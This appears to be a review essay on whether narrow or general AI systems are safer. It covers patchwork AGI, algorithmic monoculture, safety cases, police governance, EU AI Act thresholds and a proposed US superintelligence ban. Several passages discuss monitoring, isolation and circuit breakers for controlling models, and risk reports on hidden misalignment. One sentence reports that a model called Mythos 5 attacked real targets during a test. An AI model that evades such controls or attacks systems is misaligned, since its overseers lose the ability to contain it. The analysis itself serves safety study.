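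Drexler doubted that competition would force people to hand over their most important decisions. Speed matters in tactical choices, such as steering a missile away from an obstacle, and people may well delegate those. Strategic choices have higher stakes, but speed matters less and people have time to evaluate advice. This weakens Branwen's argument when it is applied to a company's five-year plan, but not to its insurance claims. Drexler's later *Framework for a Hypercapable World* maintains that "intelligence is a resource, not an entity", and recommends structured workflows over autonomous agents.

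Matthew Barnett replied in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) that Drexler had written just before foundation models changed the economics. If automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, automating ten costs $10 trillion. If a company can instead train a general model for $999 billion and adapt it to each task for $1 billion, automating all ten costs $1.009 trillion. These numbers are invented, but a general model does save money whenever the tasks share most of what a model has to learn.

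Barnett still expected specialised products, because a large general model costs more to run than a small one cut down for a single task. Developers can save on training by sharing a few general base models, then save on running costs by adapting these into many specialised ones. Google's practice of building a robotics model on Gemini 3.5 Flash fits this pattern. But restraint depends most on limiting what a model can do, and a model adapted to one task may keep much of what its base model learned.

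General models also produce some of the best results. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Claude, the company's general-purpose AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Aguirre had argued that some of the most capable systems, including ones that play games or make scientific predictions, are narrow. AlphaFold is still an example, but mathematics would have seemed just as well suited to a specialised system.

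The proof doesn't show whether a specialised mathematics system would have failed, since that depends partly on how much broad training a narrow skill needs. It also supports Drexler in one respect, which is that mathematicians did not have to trust Claude, because a program with a single narrow job could confirm the result. The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This would be much harder to arrange for a legal brief or a treatment plan, which no program can check line by line.

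### Narrow systems that combine into a general one

Drexler wanted services to add up to general capability. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) warn that this could happen without anyone intending it. They call the result "patchwork AGI", a network of limited agents that can together do what none can do alone. In their example, one agent coordinates a financial report and sends a second to search for news and company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trends.

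They expect specialists to flourish because, as Barnett argued, a leading general model is too expensive to run for most tasks. Common standards for communication between agents then make it easy to connect them. The network might become generally capable without anyone noticing, since each agent in it would still look limited. The change could also be sudden if someone introduced a better coordinating program.

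*Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model of agents that take on different roles. In the model, an operator can make the group start to coordinate just by improving the routing or reducing noise in the messages. The agents themselves don't change, so testing them individually would not detect the transition. The result is theoretical, and real networks may behave differently, but it shows a weakness in any safety case that rests on testing services one by one.

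The weakness becomes more serious as the number of possible connections between services grows. If 50 services each need 30,000 clean tests, they need 1.5 million in all. If any service may call any other, there are 1,225 possible pairs, and testing each pair equally thoroughly would take nearly 37 million more tests. If the operator fixes the services in a single chain, there are only 49 links, which would take about 1.5 million more tests. Specialisation therefore makes a system more predictable only if someone also controls which parts can work together. Aguirre accepts composite systems on much the same condition, that people can monitor and understand how the components interact.

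Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping networks of agents inside a controlled market, cut off from the open internet, with people checking outputs before they affect the outside world. These checks would make people a bottleneck again, so Branwen's argument applies here too.

### Security and the separation of powers

*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (2025) defines a system's generality by the number of tasks that outside users can ask it to do. By this definition, a trillion-parameter network that only recommends videos is specialised. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine favour specialisation but begin with arguments against it. Excessive specialisation bores and harms human workers, but they see no such objection for software. A statistical argument against specialisation is more troublesome.

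Stein's paradox says that someone estimating three or more unrelated quantities can do better by combining the data than by treating each quantity separately. In the simplest case there are k measurements, x, each with a random error of variance 1. The combined estimate shrinks all of them by the same factor:

estimate = (1 − (k − 2) / ‖x‖²) × x

If the measurements are 2, 1 and 2, their squares add up to 9, so each measurement shrinks by a ninth, to about 1.78, 0.89 and 1.78. Whatever the true values are, this rule has a lower expected total squared error than using the unadjusted measurements. By analogy, a model that learns from everything should beat a set of specialists.

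However, the guarantee covers only the total, and the estimate of any single quantity may get worse. A hospital that needs a model to assess moles gains nothing from a better average across moles, tax law and chess. El-Mhamdi and his co-authors also object that the result doesn't account for the computation required and assumes that all the data are safe to learn from. General models learn from huge collections of web pages, some of which contain private information or text planted to corrupt the model. The more varied the collection, the harder it is to spot the planted text.

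The positive case for specialised systems comes from software engineering. Engineers divide a complex system into modules with clearly defined jobs so they can test or replace each one separately. SHA-256, for example, is a function that only turns files into short digital fingerprints. Experts have been able to study it for decades, and most modern software relies on it. Engineers can also give each module only the access it needs, a rule called least privilege. A translation module without internet access can't send a customer's files to a stranger, even if an attacker has tampered with it.

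El-Mhamdi and colleagues compare this with the constitutional separation of powers, which prevents one person from making the laws, enforcing them and judging cases. They also recall the company towns of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, where one firm was employer, landlord and shopkeeper. The company-town analogy is suggestive, but those towns failed for many reasons, and the engineering argument is stronger without it. Separating modules also does not prevent every misuse. If a module that drafts emails can send them without a check, an attacker can use it to spread spam even if it has no other privileges.

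### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept much of this engineering but not the conclusion that the AI itself must be narrow. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which are also general-purpose. It distinguishes an AI's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. They expect AI's capabilities to keep growing, and argue that people can prevent a loss of control by limiting the power they give it.

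Their methods include least privilege, audits before and during use, monitoring that calls in a person when something looks wrong, circuit breakers that halt a system when it passes a safety limit, and reversible actions. They agree with Branwen that requiring a person to approve every decision is usually a poor safeguard, because the person starts approving decisions without properly checking them or the company loses to a less careful rival. But they regard this as only one, extreme form of oversight.

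They also describe the failure of a narrow system, a tool sold by the health software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it could flag cases that doctors had already recognised. Good test results may therefore not hold in use, even for a system with a single task and a single output.

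Narayanan and Kapoor cite self-driving cars as evidence that institutions can enforce safety. Waymo, which they describe as the most cautious of four companies, became the leader, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. This is encouraging, but safety is easier to enforce for self-driving cars than for language models, because cars crash in public and regulators can take them off the road. A language model that helps someone write malicious software leaves less evidence and needs no licence.

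The experiments on AI agents give their approach partial support. Software that blocked forbidden tool calls reduced leaks of personal data in every model that Cartagena and Teixeira tested, however restrained the model was on its own. But outside controls work only if people remember to apply them, and even the UK AI Security Institute, which exists to test dangerous models, left internet access on during the test in which Mythos 5 attacked real targets. Such controls also limit what a model can do more than what it can tell people. A general model that can only write text can still explain how to make a nerve agent, whereas a translation system that has never learned chemistry cannot.

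Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence depends on their belief that AI will not be much more capable than people who use AI. They predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Experiments in which a chatbot raises money for charity don't settle the prediction about persuasion, because people often give to charity willingly. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although pressure to remove human checks may be greatest between rival armies.

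### One flaw in many products

Another argument for specialised systems is that when institutions across the economy use separate ones, a mistake in one system affects only one institution. Bommasani and colleagues warned in 2021 that every product built on a foundation model may inherit its flaws. If banks, clinics and employers all use the same model, they may all fail on the same day or reject the same person. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) traces the formal version of this concern, known as algorithmic monoculture, to work by Kleinberg and Raghavan in 2021.

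Copies of one model add surprisingly little to each other. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten agents built on the same model answer 50 forecasting questions. If the errors of N forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, the group is worth this many independent ones:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

The average correlation was about 0.68, so ten agents were worth about 1.4 independent ones. By the same formula, even a thousand would be worth less than 1.5. The group got 67.6% of the questions right, no better than a single agent's 70.2%. A bank that asks a second copy of its model to check the first therefore gets much less protection than it might expect.

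Using models from different companies may reduce shared errors less than people hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Pairs from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models from different companies.

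The team also simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly selected language model, the share was about 20%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so the rejections weren't necessarily all mistakes.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, showed that such correlations depend heavily on what the researcher counts as independent behaviour. Suppose two models each answer 95% of easy questions and 45% of hard ones correctly on a test with equal numbers of each. Each scores 70%, so a simple calculation predicts that both will be right or both wrong on 58% of questions (0.7² + 0.3²). But the true figure is 70.5% even if neither model influences the other, because the same questions are hard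 for both.

When Jo and colleagues allowed for question difficulty, most of the apparent excess agreement between models in two large datasets shrank, and some of it turned slightly negative. In a second experiment, the correlation seemed to vanish when they analysed OpenAI's models alone, but it reappeared as they added models from other companies. If all the models in a sample share a blind spot, the method classifies the questions they miss as hard. Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the models agreed because the questions were hard or because the models shared blind spots.

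The cause makes no difference to an applicant whom every employer rejects, but the remedy depends on it. If the questions are hard, a different model will fail on them too. If the models share a flaw, a varied set of models would help. Such variety is possible in principle, since *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that many tasks allow several equally accurate models that disagree about individual people.

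In either case, the argument supports diversity more than specialisation. A thousand narrow products made from one base model could all share its flaws, while five general models developed independently might not have the same flaws. Barnett adds that having only a few base models makes the industry easier to control, because a regulator has fewer companies to watch. A repair to one base model could also reach many products, provided that customers adopt the new version.

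### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how long a delay in medical research is worth accepting for a lower risk of disaster. Much of it turns on questions that evidence could answer:

- How much performance does a customer lose by using a specialist, or a system that only advises? A fair test would compare it with a general agent at the same total cost, including training, running and human review.
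- Do systems trained only to predict begin to pursue goals as they become more capable? Bengio and colleagues think that careful design can prevent this, while *Aren’t AIs just tools?* presents agent-like behaviour as a usual result of training for effectiveness.
- Can tests of separate services predict what a network of them will do? Drexler's approach needs this to be largely true, at least when people fix the connections.
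- Do models fail together because they share a flaw or because some questions are hard? Only a flaw would give customers a reason to pay for variety.
- Do permissions, monitoring and circuit breakers still work when the system inside them is more capable than the people who designed them? Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to stay close enough to the abilities of people who use it for the question not to arise, and Aguirre expects the opposite.
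- Can governments enforce limits on computing power or autonomy when breaking them is profitable? Aguirre points out that only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, which would make enforcement easier for as long as that remains true.

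## Safety assurance and law for systems without a fixed purpose

Evidence on those questions may take years to gather, but hospitals and regulators have to decide now whether a particular system is safe enough to use. Engineers in older industries usually decide by stating what the system is for, listing the ways that use could hurt someone, and showing that each hazard is under control.

The hospital's mole classifier suits this method. Its intended use might be to sort photographs of adults' moles, taken with one type of camera, before a dermatologist sees the patient. One hazard is a missed cancer. If 200 of 10,000 patients a year have cancer and the classifier misses 5% of those cancers, it misses ten. If the dermatologist catches seven of the ten, three go undetected, and the hospital can compare that number with how many it missed each year before it had the classifier. The calculation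 depends on the intended use, which determines who the patients are, what counts as a mistake and who checks the result.

The developer of a general model can't finish the first step, listing the hazards, because it doesn't know who will use the model or for what. It then can't show that it controls the hazards nobody has listed. More testing doesn't solve this, since even 200 combinations of task and input can require millions of tests.

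### The system-safety critique

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), a response to the first International AI Safety Report, concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. It draws on system safety, a discipline that has dealt with hazards in software-based systems for decades. Its practitioners treat safety as a property of a whole system of machines, people and organisations working towards a goal. On this view, nobody can make a model safe in isolation, because it is only one component of the system.

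Dobbe also separates safety from reliability. Suppose a model transcribes a doctor's spoken prescription perfectly, but the doctor said the wrong dose and the clinic has stopped checking transcripts. The patient gets the wrong dose even though the model is reliable. Dobbe objects, too, to calling foreseeable malfunctions "unintended harm". For example, a company that sells legal advice from a model known to invent court cases can't treat the first invented case as an accident.

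As Dobbe points out, the International AI Safety Report itself acknowledged that technical methods for general-purpose AI offer none of the quantitative risk estimates or guarantees available in other safety-critical fields, and that tests often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world.

The critique is convincing against anyone who calls a model safe without saying where and how people will use it, but less so for hazards that hardly depend on the setting. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whether they come from a homework helper or a bank's assistant, so a developer can sensibly assess how well its model withholds them without knowing which product will use the model.

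### Evidence for police forces

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) examine what happens when a public service switches from narrow tools to general ones. They focus on policing because police were among the first to use algorithms for decisions that affect people's liberty. Official guidance on AI tends to ask for the same four things, and Relins and Birks argue that each was feasible only because the tools were narrow.

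| What the guidance asks for | With a narrow tool | With a general model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Developers define the right answer in advance and count errors | Open-ended text has no agreed standard of correctness |
| Freedom from bias | Auditors compare error rates between groups | A slanted judgement in free text produces no error rate to compare |
| Explainability | Analysts vary the inputs and see which ones change the result | The model writes a fluent explanation that may not be the real one |
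| Accountability | The tool supplies a score and an officer decides | The model does much of the analysis that the officer used to do |

Building a narrow tool already involves most of the work of checking whether it is safe. A general model can be given a new task with just a prompt, so safety checks become a separate, optional step. The cost of building narrow tools also kept their number low enough for auditors to keep up, and police forces could learn something about their own face-matching systems from a finding about another force's.

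Police strategies mostly rely on two safeguards, expert evaluation and human review, and Relins and Birks think general models undermine both. Experts need a standard to judge against. Reviewers face text that training has made persuasive, and in a study by Zhou and colleagues, people checking answers often accepted plausible mistakes. Relins and Birks recommend that forces use the simplest technology that will do the job, which means a narrow tool where one is viable, and pause operational use of general models until an independent national body has produced adequate evidence.

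Relins and Birks's claim about accuracy goes a little too far. Epoch AI's staff marked open-ended work against an employee's grading criteria and got usable scores, though this took expert time and judgement. Relins and Birks also admit that narrow tools have a poor record in criminal justice. They show that people can find a narrow tool's faults more easily, but not that it has fewer of them.

### Assessment of each deployment

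One reply is that nobody uses a general model for everything at once. A police force could assess one use of a model at a time, just as builders assess the safety of a particular bridge rather than of steel in general. Dobbe's own premise that safety is a property of whole systems also supports this approach.

Relins and Birks object that a model carries its tendencies into every product, so a tailored interface can make a general model look like a narrow tool. Whether they are right probably depends on how much the deployment restricts the model's output. If a police force has a model answer only whether a crime report mentions a knife, the force can label 3,000 old reports, count the model's errors and compare them between districts, as it would with a classifier. If the same model summarises witness statements, the force first has to decide what a good summary leaves out, and two detectives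 may disagree about that.

Staff can also think of new uses faster than analysts can assess them. If a force's staff think of 50 uses a year and each assessment takes an analyst two months, the force needs more than eight full-time analysts. When the developer replaces the model, they have to redo some of that work. A steel supplier publishes the strength of its beams, but no general model comes with comparable figures for the tasks its buyers have in mind.

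Even careful buyers can't cover every hazard this way. A model may cause harm while its developer is still training or testing it, before there is any deployment to assess, and a determined attacker won't keep to the deployment's stated purpose. The developer has to deal with those hazards itself.

### Arguments from weakness and from safeguards

Developers have responded by arguing about particular catastrophes instead of particular uses. For a harm that the model itself might try to cause, the argument has roughly this form:

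risk ≈ P(able) × P(tries, if able) × P(nobody stops it, if it tries)

Suppose a developer puts these three probabilities at 1%, 10% and 20%, which makes the risk 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. If the next model is certainly able to cause the harm and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 2%, or 1 in 50. The argument that a model is too weak to cause harm is therefore the easiest to make, but also the first to stop being valid as models improve. The other two probabilities may also rise with the first, because a more capable model is harder to monitor.

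Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, follows this order. On misalignment, it first claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to do harm covertly. It then argues that serious hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent most of the remaining kinds from causing a catastrophe. The limitations it lists include the possibility that the models may have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes and that relevant abilities may change suddenly with scale.

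METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They were less persuaded by the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could find gaps in the reasoning but couldn't check the evidence behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

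It is hard to prove even that a model is too weak to cause harm. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's abilities, because the tasks weren't hard enough. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model's results fitted the existing trend. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, although it agreed that catastrophic risk was low. Breadth adds to the work because a developer needs a separate argument for each kind of harm that the model is too weak to cause it, and results on hard software tasks are little evidence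 of a model's abilities in biology.

Once a model is strong enough, its developer has to base the safety argument on safeguards. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risk. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any leading training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal it has not reached, because new and complex behaviour appears at each new level of capability.

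OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out different safeguards for three stages. During research, OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI tests a model's alignment before staff use it, then monitors it closely. Before public release, the company adds protection against misuse. A review precedes each move to the next stage.

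The isolation stage almost entirely avoids the problem of intended use. If nothing can get out of the environment, one safety argument covers every ability the model has, whether in chemistry or hacking. That argument holds only while the model stays isolated. After release, its uses are open-ended again and the developer must return to listing hazards one by one.

### General-purpose models in EU law

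The European Union's AI Act mostly regulates AI by intended use. Software that screens job applicants, for example, faces stricter rules than software that recommends films. A model without a fixed use doesn't fit that scheme, so lawmakers wrote a separate chapter for general-purpose models. That chapter began to apply on 2 August 2025.

According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a model falls under the chapter if it can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and others can build it into various products. This is close to the meaning of generality used so far, but it gives no number of tasks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* therefore offers a rule of thumb with two parts:

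- developers used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train the model
- the model can generate language, or can turn text into images or video

A network with 8 billion parameters passes the first part after about 2.1 trillion training tokens, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the Commission first proposed 10²² and raised the figure after a public consultation. The Commission acknowledged that computation is an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

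The test is easy to apply, but it can wrongly include some models and exclude others. A speech transcriber trained with 10²⁴ operations would pass because it produces text, although it does only one job. A robot model that outputs only movements would fail, however many jobs it could do. The Commission allows exceptions in both cases, and a regulator then has to judge the range of tasks the model can actually do. The second part of the test also does not depend on a model's inputs. A model that accepts text, images, video and sound is treated the same as one that accepts only text, even though each extra type of input is another place where the model may fail to refuse a harmful request.

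All providers of general-purpose models have duties on documentation, transparency and copyright. Providers whose models present "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which the European Commission says include risks to fundamental rights and safety and the loss of control over the model. CADE gives the main criterion for systemic risk as 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the first threshold, though a model can also qualify on others. The extra duties therefore depend more on computation than on breadth. Computation is a reasonable rough guide to capability, but the threshold will cover fewer dangerous models as developers learn to get more capability from the same amount of computation.

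OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company applies these duties. Its process covers released models and, in some cases, models used only internally, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight. Covering internal models is sensible because a model can escape control before it is released.

### The ban on nudification

On 2 December 2026 the EU began to apply a ban on AI-generated sexual or intimate content made without consent and on child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) quotes the wording, which covers selling, putting into service or using a system that generates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts without that person's explicit consent. The maximum fine is €35 million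 or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the 7% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million.

The EU ban on AI nudification apps targets a use and applies to both narrow and general systems. A website that only undresses people in photographs cannot be made lawful. A general image editor may stay on the market, but only with adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). For a general model, the ban is therefore a legal duty to guard against one harm. Regulators can list this hazard, look for it and fine a company over it without deciding whether the model is safe in general.

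Deciding what counts as adequate will be difficult, because consent isn't visible in a photograph. Enforcement also lags behind the law. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported a day later that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge the ban, but operators of such sites may be much harder to reach than a large company with European customers. A law of this kind also usually follows the harm, and Grok's users had been publicly editing photographs of women and children nearly a year earlier.

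### A proposed American ban on traits

Lawmakers can also ban a type of system regardless of its use. US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), in the magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with even one of the listed "precursor" traits, and would pause the development of advanced AI. It has not become law. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

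Superintelligence and self-improvement are both distinct from breadth. A program that only designed better training methods could improve itself while being narrower than any chatbot. Breadth alone would also be a poor basis for a ban. Such a ban would cover Gato, which could do hundreds of tasks in 2022 and posed no threat to anyone, but not a system that only broke into computers. Aguirre's three-part test would exclude Gato, but its strict liability would not cover the hacking system either.

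A ban on traits doesn't require anyone to foresee how people will use a system, which is its main advantage over the EU's rule on nudification. But someone still has to establish that a system lacks the forbidden trait. If the trait is an ability, a regulator would need evidence that the system can't do something, which is the kind of evidence METR's hardest tasks could not provide for Mythos 5.
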